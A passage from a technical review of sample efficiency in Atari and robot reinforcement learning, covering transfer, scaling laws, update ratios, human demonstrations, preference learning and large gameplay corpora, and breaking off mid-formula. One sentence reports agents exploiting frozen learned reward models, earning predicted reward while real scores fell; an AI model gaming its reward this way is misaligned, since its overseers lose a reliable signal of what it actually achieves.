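In 2025, Nauman and colleagues tested more directly how transfer depends on model size, but with simulated robots. They pretrained BRC, their large value network, on three, six or nine humanoid robot tasks, then trained it online on three new ones. The final score rose with both network size and the number of pretraining tasks.

On 15 other robot tasks, one agent started from the pretrained weights, while another started from random weights but had all the earlier recordings in its memory. The pretrained agent learned faster, so having the old recordings does not fully replace starting with a network that has already learned from them.

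BRC first learned to handle 85 objects with a robot hand, each with its own task embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the task. For 29 new objects, the researchers left the network unchanged and used 300 interactions to pick the old embedding that worked best. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Handling a new object with the same hand is more like playing a new mode of Breakout than learning a new game, and the humanoid tasks are also closely related. The results show that larger value networks can transfer better between similar tasks, but they don't show whether Atari games are similar enough to benefit in the same way.

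### How many new games repay the pretraining

Pretraining saves play overall only if the agent goes on to learn enough new games. Let P be the interactions spent on pretraining data. Suppose that reaching a target score in a new game takes N₀ interactions from scratch and N₁ after pretraining. The number of new games needed to break even is

P ÷ (N₀ − N₁)

For XTRA, the recordings came from EfficientZero agents saved at 12 stages of their training. They contain about 1 million interactions per game, and the agents had played another 100,000 to get that good. Eight games therefore cost about 8.8 million interactions. Xu and colleagues compare scores at a fixed budget, so N₁ has to be a guess. If XTRA needed 50,000 interactions to match what EfficientZero reaches in 100,000, it would break even after

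8.8 million ÷ 50,000 = 176 new games

Even if it needed no play at all in the new game, the answer would be 88.

The same calculation for the other agents gives:

| Pretraining and comparison | P | Saving per new game | Games to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTRA, compared with EfficientZero | 8.8 million | 50,000 (assumed) | 176 |
| Scaled Q-learning on variants, compared with DQN | 400 million or 2 billion | 11.75 million | 34 or 170 |
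| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, compared with DQN | 4.1 billion | at most 49.5 million | at least 83 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, compared with a specialist that needs 100,000 | 4.1 billion | at most 100,000 | at least 41,000 |

Scaled Q-learning has two values because its paper describes two sets of recordings and does not specify which one the transfer tests used. It used 3 million frames instead of 50 million, and part of that reduction comes from the better network.

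The figures for the Multi-Game Decision Transformer rest on the generous assumptions that it matches the specialist's score and that someone can produce 500,000 suitable interactions without first training an agent on the new game. In the experiment, DQN had already trained for its full 50 million interactions on each new game, so the transformer saved no interactions.

The result depends most on which specialist the generalist is compared with. Compared with DQN, pretraining on 4.1 billion interactions could save as many interactions as it used after 83 games. BBF needs only 100,000 interactions to do about as well as DQN, so pretraining can save so few per game that making up the 4.1 billion would take far more games than were ever made for the console.

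A larger network can lower N₁ but not P. If a larger XTRA needed 40,000 interactions per new game instead of 50,000, the break-even point would fall from 176 games to 147. Pretraining on only the 100,000 interactions that each EfficientZero agent played while learning would cut P to 800,000 and the break-even point to 16 games, provided it still worked as well. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but their agent did learn from recordings that included poor play, so it seems worth trying before building a larger network.

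## How many interactions a larger model saves

If larger networks need fewer interactions to reach the same performance, we can ask how many interactions a given increase in parameters saves. Researchers have estimated this for simulated robots and for a few games outside Atari. It can't be estimated from the main multi-game Atari studies alone, because they compare model sizes only at a fixed number of interactions.

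### Curves of equal performance

A *curve of equal performance* joins the combinations of parameters P and interactions per game N that give the same score. Drawing the curve also requires a rule for the number of training updates. This is usually a fixed update-to-data ratio, so an agent with half as many interactions also makes half as many updates.

A simple assumption is that an agent falls short of a perfect score for two separate reasons, too few parameters and too little play, and that each part shrinks as a power law:

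shortfall = A ÷ Pᵃ + B ÷ Nᵇ

In an invented case with a = 0.5, a small model has 10 million parameters and a large one has 40 million. After 100,000 interactions per game, the shortfall due to model size is 30 points for the small model and 15 for the large one. The shortfall due to limited play is 30 points for both. The small model therefore scores 40% and the large one 55%.

To reach 55%, the small model has to halve its play part from 30 points to 15. The exponent b determines how much play that takes:

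| b | Interactions the small model needs for 55% | Saving from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 400,000 | 4-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.6 million | 16-fold |

All three cases give the same plot of score against model size at 100,000 interactions. Adding more model sizes would not distinguish them, because the effect of b is visible only when the number of interactions changes.

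The saving also depends on the target score. With b = 0.5, the large model needs about 44,000 interactions to match the small model's 40%, a 2.25-fold saving. At 55% the saving is fourfold. At 70% there is no meaningful ratio, because the small model can't reach that score however long it plays.

### A fitted law for live play

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) fitted a law of this kind to agents that each learned a single task through live play. They used three games from Procgen (a set of games with randomly generated levels), a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits.

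Game scores often rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, an agent has to learn some aiming and dodging to earn 5 or 10 points, but needs little more skill to earn 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, I, which is the least computation with which a model of any size reaches that score. They counted computation as parameters times interactions. Their law is

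I^(−β) = (P_c ÷ P)ᵃ + (N_c ÷ N)ᵇ

where β, P_c, N_c, a and b are constants fitted to each task. For the hard version of StarPilot, a is 0.453, b is 0.533, P_c is 0.00455 and N_c is 13.1. The models had between about 19,000 and 10 million parameters and trained for 200 million interactions.

These constants are enough to calculate a curve of equal performance. The target here is the level that the default model, with 1.24 million parameters, reaches after 200 million interactions:

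| Parameters | Interactions needed | Computation (default = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 155,000 | never reaches it | – |
| 310,000 | about 12 billion | 15 |
| 620,000 | 480 million | 1.2 |
| 1.24 million | 200 million | 1 |
| 2.5 million | 127 million | 1.3 |
| 5 million | 97 million | 1.9 |
| 10 million | 81 million | 3.2 |
| unlimited | 54 million | – |

The curve is steep for small models and flattens for large ones. Doubling the default model saves 37% of the play, the next doubling saves 24% and the one after that 16%. (The 12 billion is far beyond the range of the experiments and shouldn't be taken literally.)

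Hilton and colleagues similarly extrapolated that an infinitely wide network would match the final performance of their largest model with about half the interactions. They estimated that it would still need 18 million interactions to average 20 points in StarPilot, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person. They call this comparison unfair, since people already know how to recognise objects on a screen. Still, it suggests that size alone would not make this method anywhere near as efficient as a human.

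The best model size depends on how much computation each interaction with the environment takes. If interactions take none, the default model reaches the target with the least computation of the sizes in the table. If each interaction takes as much as running a 10-million-parameter model, the 5-million-parameter model needs the least in total. Hilton and colleagues conclude that using a model that takes much less computation to run than its environment is usually inefficient.

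The constants can't be applied to Atari because they vary widely between tasks. To use computation most efficiently, a model of a given size has to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on the digit task. Hilton and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact values, partly because they measured performance at several budgets from a single training run instead of tuning the learning rate for each budget.

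### Dividing a computing budget in Atari and NetHack

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more data for plain imitation. They used eight Atari games, with a separate agent for each, and NetHack, a dungeon game that is still very hard for learned agents.

For each budget C, they trained models of several sizes and found the one with the best result. They then fitted

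- best model size = k₁ × C^α
- best number of training samples = k₂ × C^β
- lowest loss = k₃ × C^γ + k₄
- highest score = 1 ÷ (k₅ × C^δ + k₆)

with γ and δ negative, so that loss falls and the score rises. (Some of the fits for size and samples also had an added constant.) These forms described the Atari results well, and in seven of the eight games the imitators reached their expert's score. The exception was Space Invaders, where the budgets were too small. The exponents differ from game to game, and in Phoenix the size that gave the best score did not change significantly with the budget.

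Tuyls and colleagues estimated the exponents for NetHack with two fits, one using only the best model at each computing budget and the other using all the models. They also trained NetHack agents through live play, and for those agents the second fit left out the lowest budgets.

| Measure of performance | Models used in the fit | α (size) | β (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss | best only | 0.61 | 0.39 |
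| Imitation loss | all | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Imitator's game score | best only | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitator's game score | all | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Live agent's game score | best only | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Live agent's game score | all except at the lowest budgets | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The exponents α = 0.61 and β = 0.39 describe how model size and the number of samples should grow together as computation increases. The best use of ten times the computation is a model 4.1 times as large and 2.5 times as many samples, which also improves performance. The exponents therefore don't show how many fewer samples a larger model would need to reach the same performance.

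The laws can be useful for planning. They forecast the loss of a 138-million-parameter NetHack imitator trained on 40 billion samples almost exactly, but they are much less certain for live play. Tuyls and colleagues used both fits to forecast what an agent would need to reach the average human score in NetHack. One fit gives 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, and the other gives 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions. The forecasts use about the same computation but differ 14-fold in interactions. The live experiments had only one training run per point.

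The Atari results also don't show that imitation reduces the number of environment interactions needed. Tuyls and colleagues trained each expert for 50 million steps, then recorded about 1 billion samples of its play, 20 times the number of training steps. They leave learning from scarce data to future work.

### More updates in place of more play

An agent can also learn more from the same play by making more updates. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured this trade for Q-learning-type agents on simulated-robot tasks. They found that the interactions needed to reach a fixed score follow

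N = N_min + (c ÷ u)ᵈ

where u is the update-to-data ratio, and N_min, c and d are fitted constants. Suppose N_min is 50,000, d is 0.5, and the second term is 100,000 at one update per interaction. The agent then needs 150,000 interactions at that ratio and 75,000 at 16 updates per interaction. Halving the play in this way takes eight times as many updates, and no number of updates brings the play below 50,000.

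In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) also considered model size. They studied how to divide computation between a larger network and more updates so that the agent needs the fewest interactions with the environment. The answer depends partly on the batch size, the number of stored moments used in each update. Larger batches quickly made the value estimates of small networks less accurate, but did not harm large networks.

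Using the same training settings for every model can bias a comparison of model sizes. For example, a large batch may hurt the small models, which would make the larger ones appear to save more interactions than they do. Ideally, a comparison would tune the batch size and update-to-data ratio separately for each model size.

### A direct measurement on 80 robot tasks

Nauman and colleagues measured how many interactions BRC, their large shared value network, needs at different sizes, which is the closest thing to the missing Atari result. A single network learned 80 tasks from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite through live interaction, using 12 kinds of simulated robot bodies.

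Nauman and colleagues trained BRC with about 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and 1 billion parameters, widening the network each time. For each size, they recorded how many interactions BRC needed to reach 50%, 75% and 100% of the final score of TD-MPC2, a world-model agent trained offline on 6 million recorded expert interactions per task.

The larger networks needed fewer interactions at all three levels. With 1 billion parameters, BRC matched TD-MPC2 after about 64,000 interactions per task. The counts for the other sizes appear only in a plot. Nauman and colleagues found that a straight line in logarithmic space fit the results well at each level, which means that each doubling of the network cuts the interactions needed by about the same percentage.

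This is good evidence that a larger network can need fewer environment interactions when it learns many tasks. Nauman and colleagues write that the improvement continues past 1 billion parameters, but their results only support a trend up to that size, the largest they tested. A straight line through four sizes also can't show whether still larger networks would reach a minimum number of interactions, like the one in the law of Hilton and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter result comes from three training runs and the others from five.

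The update-to-data ratio was 2 for every model size, counted per task as in BRC's Atari runs, so the largest network matched TD-MPC2 after about 128,000 updates. The smaller networks needed more interactions and so made more updates. With a higher ratio, they might have needed fewer interactions, so part of the measured saving may come from the choice of ratio.

The largest network needed fewer interactions, but this probably did not save computation. It has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each of its updates takes roughly 64 times as much computation. The smallest network would use as much computation in total only if it needed about 4.1 million interactions per task.

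The comparison with TD-MPC2, 64,000 interactions against 6 million, is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because BRC learned live with a value network while TD-MPC2 learned offline with a world model. Nauman and colleagues also trained BRC offline on the same recordings, and it did slightly worse than TD-MPC2. The live version did nearly 20% better than the offline one, so choosing its own actions clearly helped. TD-MPC2 may also have needed less data than the 6 million interactions it was given.

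In another test, with nine humanoid tasks and 1 million interactions per task, Nauman and colleagues found that single-task networks stopped improving with size at around 64 million parameters, while the shared network kept improving beyond 250 million. Sharing may therefore raise the size at which extra parameters stop helping, at least for tasks with the same robot body.

### Plateaus in offline training

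In two offline studies, increasing model size eventually stopped raising scores. A plateau like this can be better evidence of how many interactions a larger model saves than a rising score is. If two model sizes reach the same score from the same gameplay data, and more data would still raise that score, the larger model saves no interactions at that score.

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, tested Prompt-DT, a decision transformer that reads a short piece of recorded play to identify its task. They trained it on 10 to 160 simulated-robot tasks. Beyond 20 million parameters, larger models brought no meaningful improvement, whatever the number of tasks. The table gives the normalised scores of the smallest and largest versions:

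| Tasks | 1.47 million parameters | 173 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| 80 | 65.1 | 75.7 |
| 160 | 61.5 | 71.7 |

The larger model has 118 times as many parameters, yet on 160 tasks it scores lower than the small one does on 10.

Kong and colleagues got past such a plateau without recording more play. They trained a shared network on all the tasks, then added separate experts that each trained on a small group of tasks, and finally trained a router to combine them. The score kept rising as they added experts, but adding experts without this staged training helped only a little. Interference between tasks therefore seems a more likely cause of the plateau than a shortage of information in the recordings or too few parameters.

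The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's Atari scores, by contrast, were still rising with model size at 200 million parameters. This may be because Atari agents have to interpret images, while the robot agents receive short lists of numbers, such as joint positions, that a small network can process.

Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, reports a plateau at a much larger size. LDM-v0 is a transformer that learned to imitate specialists in about 3,000 environments, including some Atari-style games, from 9.3 billion recorded interactions. Kulak measured the share of environments in which the model reached at least 80% of the specialist's score. This share rose substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters, then appeared to level off up to 736 million.

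The evidence for this second plateau is weaker. Because memory was limited, the largest model trained with batches of 384 while the others used 1,024, so its updates were noisier. Kulak used the same constant learning rate throughout the main training setup. The measure also doesn't capture improvements such as a rise from 85% to 95% of a specialist's score. Kulak acknowledges that more experiments are needed to establish how performance changes with size.

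Neither study varied the amount of play for each model size, so even a real plateau would apply only to the scores reached with those recordings. A larger model might still need less data than a smaller one to reach a score below that plateau.

### Saving play with more tasks or better training signals

Two papers from 2026 suggest that size may matter less than what the network learns to predict.

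*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces EZ-M, a version of EfficientZero V2 that learns many tasks with one world model and plans by tree search. With only 16 million parameters, EZ-M did better overall than BRC on a benchmark of simulated humanoid tasks, although BRC was better at some stationary tasks such as sitting. The paper gives BRC's size as 1 billion parameters, but BRC's default settings correspond to about 256 million, which is still 16 times the size of EZ-M. The number of interactions a larger model saves may therefore differ between methods.

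Liu and colleagues trained EZ-M on one, four or nine humanoid tasks at a time and compared its average score on the same eight tasks. The score rose with the number of tasks, and they describe the total number of interactions as the same in each case. If so, each task in the nine-task run had only a ninth of the interactions, and the saving is very large. But they compare EZ-M with BRC, which had 1 million interactions per task, so EZ-M's limit of 1 million may also be per task. The nine-task agent would then have had nine times as many interactions in total as the single-task agent.

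They attribute this to the physics that all the tasks share. Suppose it takes D interactions to learn how the body moves and R to learn what one task rewards. Learning K tasks separately takes K × (D + R) interactions, but learning them with a shared world model takes only D + K × R. With D = 900,000 and R = 100,000, nine separate agents need 9 million interactions and one shared agent needs 1.8 million.

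Atari games don't share their physics in this way. If each game has its own D, the shared agent also needs K × (D + R), so it has no advantage. The argument could apply better to several modes of one Atari game.

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent, MR.Q, on up to 200 tasks. Besides learning values, MR.Q predicts the reward, whether the episode will end, and its own internal representation of the next situation. These predictions only help train the network, and the agent does no planning.

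MR.Q's score rose smoothly with model size, while Newt, which plans with a world model, gained less. MR.Q also improved with more data and with a higher update-to-data ratio. Across all 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster at first, with a normalised score of 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million interactions, but the two finished with similar scores.

In a separate test on two individual robot tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that enlarging a plain PPO agent brought little or no improvement, and on one task larger versions could do worse. Adding the predictions raised the score at every size. Similarly, removing the world-model loss from JOWA made it much worse at Atari.

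The 200 tasks include Atari games, adapted to accept continuous joystick movements. The published comparison of model sizes gives scores at a fixed amount of data, averaged over many kinds of tasks, so it doesn't show how many interactions a larger MR.Q would save on Atari.

### The experiment that Atari still lacks

None of the main multi-game Atari studies provides a curve showing which combinations of model size and amount of play give equal performance. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, JOWA, Mixture-of-World Models and Kim's study of prediction loss each compared model sizes on only one amount of play. Scaled Q-learning used two amounts, which is too few for a curve, and its smaller dataset also contained worse play.

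BRC would be a good agent for the experiment. It already plays the 26 games of Atari 100k with one network, and its published Atari results cover only one size. It also has no learning-rate schedule tied to the length of training, so a single run can provide scores at many budgets. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train BRC on all 26 games at four sizes, such as 10 million, 40 million, 160 million and 640 million parameters, changing only the width.
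2. Let every network play up to 800,000 interactions per game, and test it after 25,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000.
3. Tune the learning rate and batch size separately for each network size.
4. Repeat the training with one, two, four and eight updates per interaction.
5. Record the play each size needs to reach an interquartile mean (IQM) of 20%, 40% and 80% of the human score. If a network misses a target, report that it needs more than 800,000 interactions.
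6. Train specialists at the same sizes to find out whether sharing a network changes the saving.

The published BRC generalist averaged about 39% on the middle 14 games after 100,000 interactions, so at least some of these networks should be able to reach the 40% target. The 80% target would test whether the larger networks can reach scores that the smaller ones can't.

With five runs per size, one update-to-data ratio would take

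4 × 5 × 26 × 800,000 = 416 million interactions

or about a tenth of the play in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's training data. All four ratios would take about 1.7 billion, before tuning and the specialists. The computation for the largest networks would probably be a bigger obstacle than the play.

The slope of a log-log plot of interactions needed against parameter count would show how much a larger model saves. With a slope of −0.5, a network four times as large needs half as many interactions, while with a slope of −0.1 it needs only 13% fewer. Resampling the runs would give a confidence interval for the slope. Comparing the curves at different update-to-data ratios would show whether a small network could get the same saving just by training more on the data it already has.

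## Human guidance and large pretraining corpora as substitutes for play

Most of the agents described so far learned from play, either their own or another program's. People can also help an agent directly by demonstrating a game, judging its attempts or writing instructions. Kim writes that an earlier generalist, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, "requires hundreds of millions of data points or relies on human guidance". Kim is right that this agent needed a lot of data, but it did not rely on human guidance.

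### Where the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's data came from

Lee and colleagues trained their agent on recordings of DQN agents playing Atari games, with no human play. The recordings contain 100 million interactions per game and 4.1 billion in total.

Kim may have been thinking of *guided generation*, Lee and colleagues' term for shifting the network's return predictions upwards during play. This guidance is a formula that replaced the target scores people had to choose for the original Decision Transformer. Gato, the other large generalist of 2022, needs a demonstration as a prompt, but another program produced its Atari demonstrations.

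People shaped the Multi-Game Decision Transformer in less direct ways. Researchers chose the games and the strength of the upward shift, and the games' designers decided what earns points. But Kim's agents also learned from those points, and Kim's image compressor was tuned with a network trained on photographs that people had labelled.

The two projects also used similar amounts of play per game. Kim's specialists trained for up to 102.4 million interactions in each game before recording anything, which Kim's appendix describes as "hundreds of millions of environmental steps". The projects differed in how much of this play they kept for training the generalist. Kim kept 100,000 interactions per game, while Lee and colleagues kept 100 million.

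### Demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) provides the best test of human play on Atari. A person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 interactions per game, or 6 to 84 minutes at 15 interactions a second. Even the longest set would fit within the Atari 100k budget.

Their agent, DQfD, first makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. It then plays live and adds its own experience to its memory, but never deletes the demonstrations. Besides the usual Q-learning losses, it has an imitation loss for each demonstrated moment:

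max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_human)

Here m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the person's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 2.5, the loss is 2.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.3. The loss is zero only when the value of the person's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every alternative. Like the penalty in conservative Q-learning, this loss keeps the network from giving the highest value to actions that nobody in the recordings tried.

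Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. Hester and colleagues report that the other agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD was still playing during that time, so this figure is the point where the two learning curves meet, not the number of steps that the demonstrations saved.

Demonstrations help most in games where the first points are hard to find, because a few minutes of human play can include a sequence of actions that an agent might never find by chance. After up to 200 million steps, DQfD scored 40,908 in Private Eye and 4,740 in Montezuma's Revenge. The best earlier scores by deep-learning agents were 15,807 and 3,706, respectively.

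An agent that only imitated the recorded demonstrations scored below the human demonstrator in every game. DQfD beat the demonstrator's best attempt in 14 games, but it needed a great deal of its own play. How the agent uses the demonstrations also matters. Two earlier methods put them in the agent's memory without an imitation loss, and both did worse than DQfD in the two games that Hester and colleagues used for this comparison.

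### Preference judgements

A person who can't play a game well may still be able to tell good play from bad. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The agent learned from these choices without ever seeing the game's score.

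A second network learned to turn these choices into rewards. It gives each moment a reward r, adds up the rewards in each clip, and predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

e^(sum of r in clip 1) ÷ (e^(sum of r in clip 1) + e^(sum of r in clip 2))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match people's choices, while the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward.

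For each of seven Atari games, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips of the agent's play, which took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that each game required $36 of labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing. The agent still trained for 50 million steps per game, which is 500 times the Atari 100k budget. The clips contained at most 275,000 of those steps, or about 0.6%.

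The method therefore takes less human effort than having a person judge everything the agent does, but it does not greatly reduce the amount of play needed. On most games it did about as well as training on the real score, or worse. The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which an agent acting at random rarely passes another car. Contractors made exploration easier by rewarding any progress towards passing one, and the agent did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score.

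*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human preferences with the demonstrations from DQfD. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preferences alone led to no progress because none of the clips showed anything worth preferring. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

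Ibarz and colleagues put the information from preferences at a few hundred bits per hour. A demonstrator chooses among 18 actions 15 times a second, which could give up to

log₂(18) × 15 × 3,600 ≈ 225,000 bits per hour

The real figure is much lower because players often hold the same action for many steps, but demonstrations clearly carry more information per hour of human time.

Two details weaken these results as evidence for human guidance. In most of the experiments, a program that could see the game's score made the choices instead of a person. When human contractors made the choices, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The agents also still played for 50 million steps.

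People also have to keep judging while the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found ways to earn predicted reward while their real scores fell. A person can correct such mistakes as they appear by giving fresh judgements.

### Instruction manuals

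Atari cartridges came with printed manuals, and a person might read one before playing. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, tested whether an agent could use them too:

1. One language model finds the passages in the manual about the game's goal and its main objects.
2. A second language model answers a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?"
3. During play, the agent gets 5 extra points of reward for touching an object if the answer was yes, and loses 5 if it was no.

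The method considers at most ten objects, so it reduces the manual to at most ten yes-or-no answers. This may be why a short Wikipedia description worked as well as the official manual.

Wu and colleagues measured how many steps an agent with the manual needed to match what Agent57 reached in 1 million steps without it:

| Game | Steps with the manual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 600,000 | 1.67-fold |
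| Ms Pacman | 510,000 | 2-fold |
| Breakout | 8,911 | 112-fold |

This is one of the few studies that directly measure the play saved, but the 112-fold reduction is misleading. According to the caption of the results, these agents received the game's score only at the end of each game, which makes learning much harder. Agent57 without the manual scored 2 points in Breakout under those conditions, and random play scores 1.7. The manual probably helped the agent reach almost nothing 112 times faster. (The paper's main text instead describes the test as using normal rewards, in which case the target score is unknown.)

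Besides using the manual, Wu and colleagues read the positions of objects in these three games from the console's memory, after labelling about 15 screens by hand. Skiing was the only game in which they tried the full method on screen images, and there it often missed objects or confused them. The agent did 60% better than random play in Skiing but well below Agent57.

### What guidance saved in Atari

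The table shows what people contributed in these studies and how much the agents still played. The demonstration and preference figures are per game.

| Guidance | Human contribution | Agent's own play | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (Hester and colleagues) | 6 to 84 minutes of play | up to 200 million steps | higher early scores and better exploration |
| Preferences (Christiano and colleagues) | about 5 hours of judgements | 50 million steps | no need for a game score |
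| Both (Ibarz and colleagues) | demonstrations and up to 6,800 judgements | 50 million steps | about half the human time |
| Manuals (Wu and colleagues) | existing text and, in three games, about 15 labelled screens | 8,911 to 600,000 steps to match a weak agent | faster early learning |

All of these methods trained a separate agent for each game. They show that a small amount of human help can guide a specialist, but not that one network could use such help across many games. Demonstrations might suit a generalist, since imitation already works for Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Even if every game had a set as large as the largest one here, demonstrations for all 42 games would take less than 59 hours, or about 3.2 million interactions. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer used 4.1 billion, over 1,000 times as many.

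But such a small set would probably not support pure imitation, which failed to match the person even in single games. A better experiment would give demonstrations to a generalist that also plays live, such as BRC, and count them against its 100,000 interactions per game. If demonstrations can replace play, this agent should beat one that uses all 100,000 interactions for its own play, especially in games such as Private Eye.

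### What a person already knows

People learn new games quickly even without a manual or a demonstration. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much of this speed comes from recognising what is on the screen in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a game similar to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions with a different appearance but the same layout and rules, and gave each version to 120 new players. Another version looked normal, but climbing its ladders required an unusual sequence of key presses.

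| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
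| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that a key opens a door was useful, but being able to recognize something as an object mattered more. A player who notices a few distinct objects can investigate them instead of searching the whole screen.

With all the visual cues hidden, players took 11 times as long, and their movements looked almost random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes.

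In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs with normal graphics and 6,500 with uninformative ones. A learning agent with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million in both versions, so people were still about 600 times as efficient when they could not recognise the objects. They could still use what they knew about gravity and the arrow keys, and they knew that games have a goal. People can also remember a dangerous spot after dying there once, while a network may need many updates to learn this.

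The agent also had some built-in knowledge. When similar objects no longer looked alike, it needed almost twice as many interactions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes every part of the screen the same way and so tends to treat objects that look alike as similar.

Researchers can also build much more of this knowledge into an agent. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that assumes a game consists of objects with simple rules for what happens when they touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen, plans experiments to test contacts it has not yet observed, and uses the rules to plan ahead.

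EMPA and 300 people played 90 Atari-style games, which the people usually finished within 1,000 actions. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level in 79 games. A version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

This shows how valuable the right assumptions can be, but EMPA had a large advantage over an agent that learns Atari from the screen. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Its possible rules came from the language the games were written in, so the correct description was always among those it could consider.

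Such assumptions can also be wrong. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a princess in plain view and rewards hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Is two hours of play a fair budget?

Atari 100k gives an agent about as much practice as the human tester had, but the tester also had decades of experience with objects, pictures and probably other games. Someone who has been awake for 16 hours a day over 20 years has had about 117,000 hours of experience. At Atari's rate of 15 interactions a second, this would be

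117,000 × 3,600 × 15 ≈ 6.3 billion interactions

or about one and a half times the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's training data. Everyday life is not Atari play, of course, so the number only shows how much the two-hour figure leaves out. People can also get help that the benchmark does not allow. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), they learn faster still after watching an expert for a few minutes.

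A two-hour limit is sensible for measuring how much *new* play an agent needs, but not for comparing how efficiently agents and people learn. An agent that starts from random weights is at a large disadvantage to a person, while one that starts from a large pretrained model may have seen far more gameplay than any person. Allowing pretraining therefore seems fair, provided researchers report what the agent learned from before it started the game.

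### Training on thousands of hours of human play

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to give agents broad experience by training them on very large collections of human play. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected public videos in which players show their controller in a corner of the screen. A program reads the buttons and joysticks from each frame, and a network with 500 million parameters learns to predict these actions from the rest of the picture.

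The researchers started with 71,000 hours of video and removed stretches in which the player did little, because the network otherwise learned to do nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. At Atari's interaction rate, that would be about 2.2 billion interactions, roughly half as many as in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's data. In tests, the labeling program read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and the joystick less accurately.

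To measure transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the network on recordings of that game. They did this for two games and compared the results with the same network trained from scratch. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by 10% on average across different amounts of data. With 30 hours of recordings, the gain reached 52% for one type of task.

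As in the Atari transfer studies, these are relative gains with the same data, so they don't show how much data pretraining saves. Even the low-data setting here uses 30 hours, 16 times the play in Atari 100k. Commercial games are much more complex than Atari games, but such a small average gain from 40,000 hours of data suggests that much of what a player does is specific to one game.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) starts with a model that already understands text and images and trains it further on over 500 billion tokens, including more than 20,000 hours of gameplay. Annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they played, at least three times a minute, so the model could learn some of the reasons behind their actions. The model controls every game through ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs.

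In such recordings, more than 90% of actions simply repeat the previous one, for example when a player holds down a key to walk. A plain imitator can do well on this data by always repeating itself. Game-TARS therefore halves the weight of an action in the loss each time it repeats:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …

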